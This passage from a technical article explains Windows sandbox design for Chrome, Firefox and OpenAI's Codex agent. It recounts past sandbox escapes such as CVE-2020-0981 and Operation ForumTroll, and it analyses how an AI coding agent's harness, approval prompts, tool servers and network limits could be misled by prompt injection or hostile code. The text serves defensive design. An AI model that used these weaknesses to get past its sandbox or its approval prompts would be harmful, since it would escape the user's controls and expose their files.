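4. On Windows 10 and later, a separate policy forbids the renderer to create child processes.

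Forshaw considers the kernel's limit by far the most important of the four, and Microsoft accidentally weakened it in a 2019 version of Windows.

Chromium's developers added the child-process policy as a backup to the job's limit because attackers can sometimes break out of a job. Forshaw had shown this some years earlier with a flaw in the part of Windows that runs console programs. Windows records the policy in the process's token, so it can still apply if the job fails.

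Other policies make it harder for an attacker to bring new code into a process. Renderers cannot load libraries that lack an approved signature, are stored on network drives or have been labelled low integrity by Windows. The signature rule also keeps out code from other companies' software, which had caused trouble during the win32k work. Some older policies randomize where code is placed in memory or shut the process down when its memory becomes corrupted.

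One useful policy prevents a process from creating new machine code. Chrome can't apply it to the renderers that display ordinary web pages, because its JavaScript engine translates scripts into machine code to run them faster. PDFs can contain JavaScript too, but Chrome runs it in an interpreter that creates no machine code, so Chrome can apply the policy to the process that displays PDFs.

### Processes that need more access

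The renderer has the strictest sandbox settings in the browser. Other processes have to work with hardware or the internet, so Chromium loosens their restrictions as far as that work requires.

| Process | Token | Integrity level | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Second list contains only the null SID | Untrusted | Hidden |
| GPU | Second list includes Users and Everyone | Low | The user's own |
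| Audio | Looser than the GPU's, without administrator rights | Low | Hidden |
| Network, when unsandboxed | The user's ordinary token | Medium | The user's own |

The GPU process sends drawing commands to the graphics card. According to comments in Chromium's source code, a token one level stricter than the one it uses broke both DirectX and OpenGL, the two systems Chrome used for graphics. The process also needs to use windows outside its job, so the developers had to drop the job's limits on doing so and kept mainly the ban on child processes. They considered giving the process its own window as a go-between but rejected the idea because parts of the browser could wait for one another forever.

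Mozilla ran into the same problem with Firefox, which uses Chromium's sandbox code. When its developers tightened the job by one level, the GPU process could no longer reach the window it was supposed to draw in.

In Chromium's code, the second list in the GPU process's token includes Users, Everyone, the group for restricted code and the current logon session. The process can therefore read many system files, because their ACLs admit ordinary users. It cannot open letter.txt, because that file's ACL names none of those groups. The GPU process also keeps access to win32k, so an attacker who takes it over has more ways to attack the kernel than one who takes over a renderer.

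Forshaw points out that most flaws that let attackers run code are in the handling of HTML and JavaScript, which happens in the renderers. But attackers sometimes get into the GPU process, and a Pwn2Own contestant used a GPU flaw in 2016. Chromium's developers are trying to reduce the amount of code in that process. In 2025, they reported progress on a new version of ANGLE, the library that handles 3D graphics for web pages, that will let them move the library into the renderer's sandbox.

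Chrome also has a process for running AI models on the user's computer. It uses the same kind of token as the GPU process because a stricter one breaks Direct3D, DirectX's 3D graphics component. According to Chromium's code, this process also runs in an AppContainer.

The network process has been the hardest to confine. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for Chrome 128, lists it as unsandboxed on Windows. The process needs to connect to the internet, notice when the computer changes networks and use its own data files. The developers have built an AppContainer for it and added an ACL entry to those files that gives the container access. They do not add a restricted token, because the AppContainer already confines the process.

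Late in 2025, the developers turned on the network sandbox by default in the Windows source code, but *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) undid the change on 8 December. The security team was still experimenting with the sandbox in early 2026. The code also excludes Windows computers with ARM processors until the developers diagnose a problem there. Where the sandbox is off, an attacker who takes over the network process has the user's ordinary rights and can reach the user's files without exploiting a second flaw.

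### The conditions for the sandbox to work

Chromium's developers attach several conditions to their claims about the sandbox. Every important file or other object must have a sound ACL. Some software companies mistakenly give everyone full access to their files or registry keys, and the sandbox cannot protect most of these files and keys. The computer must also be free of malware before the browser starts.

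Other software must not weaken the sandbox either. The developers are particularly worried about security products, because some antivirus programs load their own libraries into other processes, including sandboxed ones. Such a library may stop working because it can't open what it needs or, worse, may give malicious code a way to reach other processes or the disk. The ban on unsigned libraries is partly a response to this problem.

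Lastly, the sandbox depends on Windows working correctly. Forshaw regards this as the main weakness of the design, because Chromium's developers cannot control how Microsoft changes Windows. They can reduce how much Windows code a renderer can reach, as they did with win32k, but they cannot check or repair what remains.

### A program rewritten to need almost nothing

Chromium can impose such strict limits because its developers can rewrite the program they confine. They divided the browser into processes, had the browser process open whatever the renderers needed, and replaced code that relied on win32k. They had to make exceptions where they could not change the code. They added a workaround for copy-protected video and gave the GPU process a less restrictive token because Windows graphics would not work with a stricter one.

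The FAQ says other software makers would have to split their programs similarly. It also advises them to sandbox only code that they "fully control" or "fully understand". Third-party code may need to create a temporary file or show a warning, and an update can introduce unplanned behaviour. Few of the programs a coding agent runs would meet that standard.

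## A Windows kernel change that weakened browser sandboxes

In Windows 10 version 1903, released in 2019, Microsoft changed one line of kernel code and accidentally removed a protection that the Chrome, Edge and Firefox sandboxes relied on. Forshaw, who helps maintain Chromium's Windows sandbox and also looks for flaws in Windows, reported the vulnerability (CVE-2020-0981), and Microsoft fixed it in April 2020. The mistake was in Windows, so the browser makers could not correct it themselves.

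### Which token a new process may have

A program can ask Windows to start another program under a token of its choice. If Windows always agreed, a hijacked renderer could leave its sandbox by starting a second process with the user's ordinary token. Some system programs hold a privilege that lets them choose any token. For all other programs, the kernel compares numbers stored in the tokens. Every token has its own number, the number of a parent token and a number for its logon session. According to Forshaw, the kernel accepts a token for a new process in two cases:

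- The token is a child of the requesting process's token, meaning that its parent number is that token's own number.
- The token is a sibling, meaning that the two tokens have the same parent number and the same logon session.

The new token's integrity level also cannot be higher than that of the requesting process.

Browsers rely on the first case to start their sandboxed processes. A code comment in ReactOS, an open-source system designed to run Windows programs, describes both cases.

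Restricted processes stayed restricted because of the parent number that Windows wrote into each restricted token. The kernel did not directly check whether either token was restricted. Suppose Ana's browser and text editor have ordinary tokens numbered 20 and 21, both with the parent number 7. The browser then makes a restricted token for a sandboxed process, and Windows numbers that token 22.

| Token | Own number | Parent number before the change | Parent number in version 1903 |
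|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Text editor | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Sandboxed process | 22 | 20 | 7 |

Before the change, token 22 was a child of the browser's token, so the browser could start a process with it. If attackers took over that process and got the editor's token, the kernel would not let them use it, because that token's parent number was 7, which made it neither a child nor a sibling of token 22.

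In version 1903, Windows copied the parent number from the browser's token instead of using that token's own number. Token 22 now had parent number 7, so the kernel treated it as a sibling of every ordinary token in Ana's session. The limit on integrity levels still applied, but the kernel no longer stopped a restricted process from using an unrestricted token. Browsers kept working because the kernel also accepts sibling tokens, and the sandboxed process's token was now a sibling of the browser's.

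Forshaw noticed the change when he tested the rule on a later version of Windows and couldn't get the kernel to refuse with any restricted token. He guesses that a Microsoft developer mistook the original line for an error and "fixed" it, perhaps because no comment explained its purpose.

Microsoft classified the flaw as a security feature bypass. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-0981* (2020), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft's current criteria do not list restricted tokens as a security boundary, but Microsoft issued a security update for this flaw in them.

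### The other three layers

Besides the kernel rule, three layers made it hard for a hijacked browser process to start a less restricted one: it could reach few tokens, its job allowed only one process, and the child-process policy restricted it from starting others.

A process must obtain a token before using it. Tokens have ACLs, as files do, but no names, so a process can open one only through the process or thread that is using it. Forshaw examined the sandboxed Chrome processes on one computer and found that only the GPU process and the audio process could open the token of an unsandboxed program. The renderers could not, because their tokens fail almost every access check. This protected most people who used Chrome on the flawed version of Windows, since attackers usually enter the browser through a renderer.

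Forshaw had already found that the GPU process could open the main browser process's token, which was enough to escape most of the GPU sandbox without a kernel flaw. He then changed Chromium so that processes at lower integrity levels could no longer copy that token.

Firefox was more exposed than Chrome because its content processes, which display web pages as Chrome's renderers do, had the same kind of token as Chrome's GPU process. An attacker who took over a Firefox content process through an ordinary web page could therefore exploit the kernel flaw.

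The job's limit applies whatever token a second process would have. Chromium backs up that limit with the child-process policy, which is less robust. Microsoft's *UpdateProcThreadAttribute function (processthreadsapi.h)* warns that the policy works only if the sandbox prevents access to handles to more privileged processes. Because the policy is part of the token, it offers little protection against an attacker who can use a different token. The four layers were therefore less independent than they might appear.

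From Chrome's GPU process, Forshaw got past the remaining layers by combining several Windows features that are not security flaws in themselves. The escape was complicated because the layers repeatedly blocked the easy route. Forshaw concluded that such measures are valuable but that an attacker can usually get around them with enough effort.

### Firefox processes that could open one another

Forshaw had planned to demonstrate the kernel flaw in Firefox, but found a different problem there that did not depend on it. Any Firefox content process could open any other with full access. The Firefox flaw, CVE-2020-12388, affected only Windows, and Mozilla (2020) rated it critical.

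Windows normally takes a process's ACL from a default list in the process's token. Forshaw explains that the default list in Firefox's content processes gave full access to the user and to the group for restricted code. Each content process had the user's SID enabled among its ordinary SIDs and the restricted-code group on its second list. When one content process tried to open another, the first pass through the ACL matched the user's entry, the second matched the group's, and Windows granted access.

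This mattered because Firefox uses Chromium's sandbox code, in which a new process briefly has a more permissive token while it loads. A hijacked content process could take over a new content process before the new one dropped that token. Firefox started content processes regularly, sometimes because the user had opened a tab, so an attacker only had to wait. Chrome was much less vulnerable because its renderers could not open other processes and it normally ran only one GPU process at a time.

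Another researcher, Niklas Baumstark, had reported a year earlier that content processes could open one another. Mozilla had tried removing the restricted-code group from the default list. This stopped the processes from opening one another, but a process could no longer open itself either. Some Windows services take on a caller's identity, try to open the caller's process, and reject the request if they can't. The change therefore broke a font cache and audio playback, and it slowed Firefox. Baumstark's report had not included a complete escape, and work on the fix stalled.

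Forshaw found a way to let each process open itself but not the others. The second list in a restricted token can include SIDs that are not among the token's ordinary groups. Forshaw therefore changed Chromium's sandbox code so that it could generate a random SID for each process and add it to both the process's second list and its ACL. A process that opens itself matches the user's SID on the first check and its random SID on the second. A different content process also passes the first check but fails the second because its random SID is different.

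### Getting the repair to work everywhere

Bob Owen, the Mozilla engineer who added the fix to Firefox, discussed it with Forshaw in the comments on Forshaw's bug report, *Firefox* (2020). In Owen's first tests, the audio problem was gone and the loss of speed apparently was too.

The random SID had no effect when Firefox ran from a network drive. Windows by default blocks restricted tokens from using network resources, so Firefox left out the second list in that case. Owen confirmed the problem by turning off the second list, after which Forshaw's demonstration of the escape worked again. He then made the user's SID deny-only when Firefox ran from a network drive. Forshaw advised against this because it would bring back the trouble with Windows services, but Owen preferred a slower browser to one with hardly any sandbox.

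The new settings also broke tests of a process that Mozilla was developing to handle network connections. Owen at first thought this could wait, because that process started before any other sandboxed process, when an attacker could not yet have hijacked one. But a hijacked process from another copy of Firefox, or from Chrome, might already be running, so Owen changed the network process to use a tighter token from the start.

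Chrome and Firefox could endanger each other because Windows did not distinguish between different vendors' sandboxed processes. If two products used the same SIDs and integrity level, a hijacked process in one might be able to open a process in the other. Forshaw therefore turned on the random SID for Chromium's GPU process in version 83, although Chrome was not directly vulnerable. Other programs built on Chromium, including desktop applications that use the Electron framework, also had to adopt the change.

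Mozilla released the fix in Firefox 76 on 5 May 2020 and adapted it for the long-term version that some organisations use. Tor Browser is based on that version, and the Tor Project's *Audit the Content Process Sandbox Level bump in ESR68.8 on Windows* called for a check that Mozilla had adapted the fix correctly and completely.

Firefox's content processes have since moved closer to Chrome's renderers. Mozilla says they drop to untrusted integrity from version 128. In June 2024, *Windows content process sandbox strengthening* (Owen, 2024) announced a stricter token for Nightly, Firefox's daily test version. The token removed read access to almost everything an ACL protects. Mozilla had to withdraw it because of problems with speed and copy-protected video, then prepared to turn it on again in August. That was more than four years after Forshaw's report, even though Mozilla's developers could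 change Firefox's own code.

### When the sandboxed program has to start others

A coding agent cannot work if it is banned from starting other programs, as a renderer is. Wiesen lists shells, Git, Python, package managers and build tools among the programs that OpenAI's Codex runs, and many of them start further programs. The four layers therefore protect an agent much less than they protect a renderer.

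| Layer | Chrome's renderer | Agent that runs shells and build tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel rule on tokens | Applies | Applies, and matters more |
| Scarcity of reachable tokens | Almost none within reach | Depends on the agent's account and token |
| Job limit of one process | Applies | Lost |
| Child-process policy | Applies | Lost for shells and most build tools |

The kernel rule matters more for a harness because a new process normally gets a copy of its parent's token. If the harness starts a shell with a restricted token, everything the shell starts is restricted too, as long as none of those programs can switch to a less restricted token. If a future version of Windows weakened the rule again, the harness would have no job limit or child-process policy to slow an attacker down.

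An agent can probably also access more tokens than a renderer can. Chromium can give renderers such a strict token because its own code discards the permissive start-up token once it is no longer needed. A compiler or package installer contains no such code. The sandbox therefore has to give it a token permissive enough for Windows to load the program, and the program keeps that token until it exits. In this respect, an agent's processes resemble Firefox's old content processes more than Chrome's renderers.

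Running the agent under a separate user account helps isolate it. The ACLs on Ana's processes and tokens would normally grant access to Ana, not to the agent's account. The kernel also requires sibling tokens to belong to the same logon session. As Forshaw describes the rule, a process in a separate logon session could not have used Ana's ordinary token as a sibling even in version 1903.

A job is still useful without the one-process limit, partly because a harness can use it to end all of an agent's processes at once. The harness could also set a higher limit, such as 200 processes, which would stop a runaway build but not an attacker who needed only one more process. Microsoft describes two settings that let child processes leave the job, and a sandbox designer should keep both off. Build tools that create their own jobs can usually still work, because Windows has allowed nested jobs since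 Windows 8.

The harness also needs to apply the restrictions before a new process runs any code. Firefox's processes were vulnerable while they started, and an agent may start hundreds of processes in an hour. Windows 10 added a way to put a process in its job as it is created. Microsoft's *A more direct and mistake-free way of creating a process* recommends this method because the process never runs outside the job.

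### Agents that share an identity

The Firefox flaw applies to agents more directly than the kernel flaw does. Suppose Ana runs two agents on separate projects, and a malicious package takes over a process in one of them. If both sandboxes use the same account and SIDs, Windows has no basis for keeping them apart and may let that process open the other agent's processes and change what they do.

Giving every process a random SID, as Firefox does, could interfere with an agent's work, because debuggers and some other development tools need to open processes they did not start. One random SID per task seems more practical. A task's programs could then open one another but would fail the second check if they tried to open a process from another task.

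Developers can also reuse an identity by accident. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) examined the source code of Microsoft's Execution Containers, preview software for confining agents. In the software's default mode on Windows, a container gets the same SID each time it runs under the same name. This is convenient for firewall rules and file permissions, which refer to the SID, but two tasks that use the same container name also share an identity. To separate them, a developer has to give each task its own container name.

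### What regression tests can replace

A regression test checks that something still works after a change. For CVE-2020-0981, the test would have started a restricted process, had it try to use an ordinary token for a new process, and checked that Windows blocked the attempt. Forshaw found the flaw in much the same way. Agent developers could run such a test on preview versions of Windows, before an update reaches their users. A harness could also run it on the user's computer after each update and not start the agent if the test failed.

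The test has to check what Windows does as well as how the developers configured the sandbox. Chromium, for example, has tests that check whether a restricted token contains its unique SID. On the flawed version of Windows, a token could have all the right SIDs and still be unsafe, because the error was in the parent number. Microsoft's Execution Containers come with a more direct test. Holmwood describes a program that runs inside a container, tries actions such as using the clipboard, and confirms that Windows blocks those the policy forbids.

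A test that passes when Windows refuses something can pass for the wrong reason. When Owen adapted the Firefox repair for the long-term version, Forshaw's demonstration failed there both with and without the repair, so its failure was not evidence that the repair worked. Owen traced the failure to a programming error in the demonstration, corrected it and confirmed that the escape now worked on the old code and failed on the new.

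Tests also cover only the dependencies developers know about. If Forshaw's guess is right, even the Microsoft developer who changed the kernel did not know that browser sandboxes depended on that line. Developers can test for this mistake now that Forshaw has described it, but the next change may affect a part of Windows that nobody has thought to test.

If a test finds a flaw in Windows, the agent's maker can report it and either suspend the agent or move it to a virtual machine until Microsoft releases an update. Users are at risk until the maker acts. During the equivalent period in 2019 and 2020, Chrome's job limit and child-process policy at least made escaping take a lot of work. An agent that has had to give up both lacks that protection, and testing does not replace it.

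## Operation ForumTroll: a flaw in the broker's communication

In March 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that attackers were escaping Chrome's sandbox on Windows and installing spyware. The attackers used a flaw (CVE-2025-2783) in the code that Chrome's broker, the browser process, uses to exchange handles with the renderers. Google could fix this flaw because it was in Chrome, unlike the 2019 kernel flaw, which Microsoft had to fix.

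### A single click

The attackers sent emails that looked like invitations to the Primakov Readings, a scientific and expert forum, so Kaspersky named the campaign Operation ForumTroll. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* lists media outlets, universities, research centres, government organisations and banks in Russia among the targets. Each email contained a personal link that worked only for a short time. Opening the link in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser was enough to infect the computer.

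The website first checked that its visitor was using a real browser, probably to screen out mail servers that open links automatically. It then delivered the attack in two stages, one to take over a renderer and the other to escape the sandbox. Kaspersky captured only the second. By the time its researchers began their analysis, the site was redirecting visitors to the forum's real website. Kaspersky's first report on the attack, *Operation ForumTroll*, explains that obtaining the renderer exploit would have meant waiting for a new wave of attacks and leaving users at risk in the meantime.

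Google released a fix for the sandbox escape on 25 March, in an update to Chrome 134. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited (MITRE, 2025). Nobody had identified the flaw used in the first stage, so it may have remained open. Kaspersky still considered the whole attack blocked, because an attacker who took over a renderer would now need another way out of the sandbox.

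On computers infected before the fix, the spyware recorded keystrokes, ran commands and searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, RTF and PDF files. This default search would have missed Ana's letter.txt, but the attackers could also order the spyware to read a particular file. The spyware changed settings in the user's own part of the registry so that other programs would load it again, even after a restart.

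Kaspersky at first attributed the attack to a state-sponsored group. It later connected the tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team, whose leaked attack on Chrome had led Forshaw to extend the win32k block in 2015. The evidence is indirect. In other attacks by the same group, Kaspersky had found a more sophisticated spyware program whose code contained the name Dante, which Memento Labs had announced in 2023 for a new product. Dante did not appear in Operation ForumTroll, but it shared code with the sandbox exploit and with the program that loaded the spyware. The shared code suggests that Memento Labs made the tools but doesn't identify the customer who used them.

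### A handle that changed its meaning

A handle is a number that has meaning only in the process that holds it. For a renderer to share an open object with another process, Windows has to make a copy of the handle that works in that process. A renderer lacks the rights to request this copy, so in Chrome it sends its handle to the browser process, which requests the copy.

Windows also has a few special values called pseudo handles. One stands for whichever process is using it, and another for whichever thread is using it, so they do not refer to any particular object. According to Kaspersky, pseudo handles made programming simpler and saved some time on older, slower computers.

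Like the word "my", a pseudo handle refers to different things depending on who uses it. In Chrome, the renderer sent the browser process a pseudo handle that meant "my thread". When the browser process passed that value to Windows, the value referred to a thread in the browser process instead of one in the renderer. Windows made a real handle to that thread, and the browser process sent the handle to the renderer. The attackers could then run their own code in the browser process, with the user's ordinary rights.

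Chrome already checked for one pseudo handle, whose value programs also use to mark a handle as invalid, but it did not check for the others.

None of the renderer's restrictions had failed. Windows had given the browser process access it was entitled to, and the browser process had passed that access to the renderer. In a press release, Kaspersky (2025) quoted its researcher Boris Larin as saying "it's as if the security boundary simply didn't exist".

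Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. A program with extensive rights acts for a caller with fewer rights, and the caller gets it to use those rights in a way its designers never intended. The privileged program doesn't need to have a memory error or run malicious code. Yason's flaw in Internet Explorer's broker, which approved one program while Windows started another, is another example. In both cases, the broker checked a request under one interpretation and Windows carried it out under another.

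### Repairs in Chrome and Firefox

Kaspersky advises other developers to make privileged processes return an error whenever a less privileged caller gives them a pseudo handle to copy. The company expects similar mistakes in other applications and in Windows services.

After Google fixed the Chrome flaw, Mozilla's developers found a similar pattern in Firefox's code for communication between processes. Mozilla (2025) released a fix on 27 March, two days after Google, and rated the flaw (CVE-2025-2857) critical. A hijacked child process could get the parent process to return an "unintentionally powerful handle". In an earlier description, kept in the US vulnerability database, NVD (2025), attackers could "confuse the parent process" into leaking handles, which is close to the textbook term "confused deputy". The flaw affected Firefox only on Windows. Mozilla's notice mentions real attacks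 on the Chrome flaw but none on Firefox.

Chrome's fix did not cover every flaw in Mojo, the system that Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. On 22 April, four weeks after the fix, a researcher known as Micky reported another sandbox escape in Mojo. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Google patched the flaw (CVE-2025-4609) in mid-May. Its public record, MITRE (2025), describes the cause in the same words as the first flaw's record: "Incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances".

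Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's security, describes both as logic bugs in the summary of the conference talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. Gough writes that the team fixed the immediate causes, then did further analysis and hardening, and expects the bugs that remain after Chrome's developers have dealt with memory errors to be logic bugs. Rewriting the broker in a memory-safe language would probably not have stopped Operation ForumTroll, because the code worked as its developers intended.

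A check for known bad values misses any value its author did not think of. A stricter design might have prevented this escape. If the browser process passed on only the kinds of object that renderers need to share, such as files and shared memory, it would refuse a thread regardless of which value represented it.

### How often attackers escape

Attacks like this are rare among the ones that security companies detect. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available, across all kinds of software. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a historic low. The report, from Google's threat intelligence group, describes five flaws that attackers used to escape browser sandboxes that year:

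| System | Flaws described | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1 | Chrome's treatment of pseudo handles |
| Android | 3 | The Android Runtime and two graphics libraries |
| Apple devices | 1 | Graphics processing |

The list may be incomplete, since the report gives no total for sandbox escapes. At least two of the Android flaws were only part of the attack, because the attackers combined them with a flaw in the kernel or a driver.

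Charrier and colleagues point out that all five depended on the operating system or the hardware, and none was a general flaw in the browser sandbox. That description fits CVE-2025-2783 only loosely, since the special values came from Windows but the missing check was in Chrome. The researchers take the low number of browser attacks as a sign that browser makers' defences are working. They also warn that attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the decline may be because fewer attacks are detected. Operation ForumTroll, for example, used short-lived links, which can leave little evidence behind.

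Attackers continued to find flaws in Chrome in 2026. By 10 November, they had exploited eight before a fix was available (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). That count includes all types of flaws, not only sandbox escapes.

Google's payments to outside researchers give a rough idea of how much harder the second step is. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the rates from October 2026 as up to $8,000 for a memory flaw in a renderer and up to $20,000 for one that lets an attacker control what is in the memory of the browser, GPU or network process. When Google revised its rewards earlier that year, it offered up to $250,000 for a full chain, which gets an attacker into the browser process, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. That is about thirty times the top rate for a renderer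 flaw.

Although a full chain earns a high reward, it no longer has to take long to build. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reports that researchers at the security company XBOW built one in six days with an OpenAI model. If attackers can work at that speed, the counts may not stay as low as they were in 2025.

### The helpers an agent relies on

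An AI agent in a sandbox also needs programs with higher privileges to act for it. A browser handles most of this work through one broker, whereas an agent may depend on several programs from different developers.

| Helper | What it does | What a request can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Edits files, fetches pages and starts commands for the model | Any path, address or command |
| Approval prompt | Asks the user to allow an action the policy would block | Whatever text describes the action |
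| Tool server | Connects the agent to a service such as mail or a database | Any action the server offers |
| Command runner | Starts programs with the sandbox's restrictions | Any program, with any options |
| Credential helper | Supplies a password or key for another service | Usually the name of a server or account |

A sandboxed process that tricks the broker can undo the sandbox, so the range of requests the broker accepts matters. Chrome's broker is the browser process, and renderers send it many kinds of message. But Chromium's developers wrote both sides of this interface, so they know every kind of message in advance and can decide what each may contain.

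Most of an agent's helpers have wider interfaces than that. A harness may accept only a few types of request, but one of them is usually "run this command". A command can name any program on the computer, and that program may interpret its options in ways the harness's developers have never seen.

**Approval prompts** differ from the other helpers because the user can be misled. If the prompt shows Ana a summary written by the model, a malicious README file may have influenced both the summary and the command. Showing the exact command avoids that, but she may not understand it, and after fifty prompts in a day she may not read it. A prompt also lets the user approve almost anything, whereas Chrome's broker refuses any request outside its rules, no matter who makes it.

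A **tool server** often holds its own login to the service it connects to. Windows may prevent the agent from opening Ana's mail files, but that won't help if a mail tool reads the same messages over the internet and returns them. The width of this interface depends on the tools. A tool that looks up the weather in a named city has a much narrower interface than anything in Chrome, while one that runs any database query it receives has a much wider one.

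**Credential helpers** have the narrowest interface, but it can still be dangerous. The caller names a server and the helper returns the password for it. Git, the program that most programmers use to track versions of their code, had a flaw (CVE-2020-5260), fixed in 2020, that let a malicious web address make it send one site's password to another. An attacker could then use that password from anywhere.

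Hostile code in an agent's sandbox, for example from a malicious package, could mislead a helper much as the hijacked renderer misled Chrome's browser process. With prompt injection, the model itself makes the request. The request can be well formed, and the model, the harness and Windows can all interpret it the same way, even if it isn't what the user wanted. No check on handles or paths can detect that mismatch with the user's intent.

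Kaspersky's rule also applies well to agents when the threat is hostile code. Agents use many names whose meaning depends on which program interprets them, such as a shortcut for the home folder. If the agent has its own Windows account, a command in the sandbox resolves that shortcut to the agent's folder, while the harness resolves it to Ana's. A helper should convert such a name to the full path it would have for the caller, or refuse it.

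Better still, the helper can avoid using its own rights. When the model requests a file edit, the harness can have a process inside the sandbox make the change, so that Windows checks the sandbox's token. Even if the harness got the path wrong, Windows would block access to letter.txt. This also limits what an injected instruction can do, because the request gets no more access than the sandbox has.

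Some helpers can't work this way because they exist to provide access the sandbox lacks. A credential helper needs the password, but it can log in to one named server for the agent without revealing it. An attacker who tricks the helper then gets one connection instead of a reusable secret. A command runner, such as the one OpenAI's Codex uses on Windows, is harder to limit because it has to start whatever program the project needs. Its developers can at least set the restrictions in advance, so that a caller can choose the command but not the token it runs with.

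## OpenAI's Codex sandbox for Windows

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on the user's computer and carries out commands chosen by a model in the cloud. Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, according to Wiesen, who joined the Codex team that month. Users could either approve nearly every command, even file reads, or let Codex run everything without limits.

OpenAI wanted a default between those extremes. Codex would read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, and it would have no internet access unless the user allowed it. The same limits had to cover every program a command started. OpenAI says Git, package managers and test runners inherit them. If a task needs more access, Codex asks the user.

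OpenAI's sandbox protects files such as Ana's letter from theft by blocking network access, whereas Enhanced Protected Mode limited file reading. Blocking the network suits developer tools, which read files all over the disk but can often work offline. This block is the main protection for Ana's private files, but it covers the commands Codex runs and not Codex itself. The harness sends each command's output to the model, so the text of any file that a command prints still leaves the computer.

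### The mechanisms OpenAI rejected

On macOS and Linux, Codex uses sandboxing tools built for those systems, but Wiesen found no equivalent on Windows. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026), an analysis from outside OpenAI, describes the Windows mechanisms as "designed for multi-user server workloads, not ephemeral sandboxes".

OpenAI decided against using an AppContainer for Codex because it could not list in advance what the agent's tools would need. Wiesen calls the AppContainer "the wrong shape for the problem". The decision meant giving up a boundary that Microsoft commits to maintaining. An AppContainer can also block network access, the task that later caused OpenAI the most trouble.

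Windows Sandbox is a lightweight virtual machine that starts with a fresh desktop and discards everything when it closes. It runs far more software than an AppContainer can and isolates it more strongly. But Codex has to work on the user's own copy of a project with the user's tools, and OpenAI would have had to build a way to connect them to the virtual machine. Windows Home also does not include Windows Sandbox.

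Integrity labels had the advantage of needing no administrator rights, but they would have opened the workspace to every low-integrity process. OpenAI therefore looked for a way to give only its own sandbox access.

### The first design: a SID that belongs to nobody

OpenAI's first design also had to work without administrator rights. It relied on a synthetic SID, which is a SID that Codex makes up and that belongs to no user or group. ACL entries that name it affect only processes whose tokens contain it. Wiesen describes the design in roughly these steps:

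1. Codex creates the synthetic SID.
2. It adds ACL entries that let this SID write, execute and delete in the workspace and in any other folder the user has listed as writable.
3. It adds entries that deny the same SID write access to three folders inside the workspace: .git, .codex and .agents. Files there can later affect what programs outside the sandbox do.
4. It starts each command with a write-restricted token. The second list in this token contains Everyone, the current logon session and the synthetic SID.

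Windows considers that list "only when evaluating write access", according to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*, so a command can read whatever Ana can.

OpenAI probably put Everyone and the logon session on the list because ordinary programs have to write to some shared Windows objects, such as the desktop, whose ACLs grant those groups access.

OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an early documentation page, describes the sandbox's token as derived from an AppContainer profile. The source code in OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox*, the first published version, instead creates it from the running Codex process's token. Someone who read only the documentation might have thought the sandbox had an AppContainer boundary when it didn't.

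At first, Codex used one synthetic SID for every workspace. The ACL entries stay on the disk, so a command working on one project could also change another that Ana had previously opened with Codex. OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the source code, shows that each workspace got its own SID in February 2026. Temporary folders and any extra writable folders still share a SID. The fix resembles Firefox's random SIDs, but it separates projects instead of processes.

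OpenAI also needed several attempts to protect folders inside the workspace. Git sometimes uses a file named .git instead of a folder, and the sandbox did not protect that file until January 2026. The macOS and Linux sandboxes protected .codex and .agents before the Windows one did. An OpenAI developer noticed the omission while documenting the feature.

### Five requests and two checks

Suppose Ana starts Codex in a project folder under the first design. Her SID is enabled in the token, and the ACLs on her files give her full control. The table shows how Windows handles five requests from a sandboxed command.

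| Request | First pass: ordinary SIDs | Second pass: Everyone, logon session, synthetic SID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file in the workspace | Ana's entry allows it | The synthetic SID's entry allows it | Allowed |
| Write to .git | Ana's entry allows it | The synthetic SID's entry denies it | Refused |
| Write to letter.txt in Ana's documents | Ana's entry allows it | No entry matches | Refused |
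| Write to a folder open to Everyone | Everyone's entry allows it | Everyone's entry allows it | Allowed, though outside the workspace |
| Read letter.txt | Ana's entry allows it | Windows skips this pass | Allowed |

The .git folder needs its own entry denying writes because it would otherwise be writable through the permission it inherits from the folder above. Windows reads a folder's own entries before the inherited ones, so it reaches the denial first. Git records every commit in .git, so committing fails in the sandbox, and Codex has to ask Ana for wider access.

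In the fourth row, Windows follows its rules correctly, but the command still writes outside the workspace. That is an escape by the definition used here, even though neither Windows nor Codex has a bug. OpenAI has documented this limit since the first version. Codex looks for folders that the Everyone group can write to and warns the user about them. OpenAI's current documentation page, *Windows*, explains that the sandbox can't fully protect folders with such broad permissions, and advises users to remove Everyone's write access where they can. Chromium's developers similarly make their claims conditional on sound ACLs.

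The last row follows from the policy. A hostile command that reads Ana's letter has not escaped, but it now has something worth sending.

### Network limits that a program could ignore

Windows Firewall could have stopped the command from sending the letter, but adding a firewall rule generally requires administrator rights. OpenAI instead tried to make network tools fail by changing the settings Codex passes to each command. Many programs check these settings for the address of a proxy, a server that relays their traffic, so Codex supplied an address where nothing answered. Similar settings made Git's connections fail. Codex also put dummy versions of two common remote-access programs where Windows would find them before the real ones.

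A tool that followed the settings failed to connect, and Codex could then ask Ana whether to allow the connection. But programs could ignore the settings, and Wiesen calls the limits "advisory". Hostile code could connect to the internet directly. Some legitimate programs would do the same because their own network code didn't check for a proxy.

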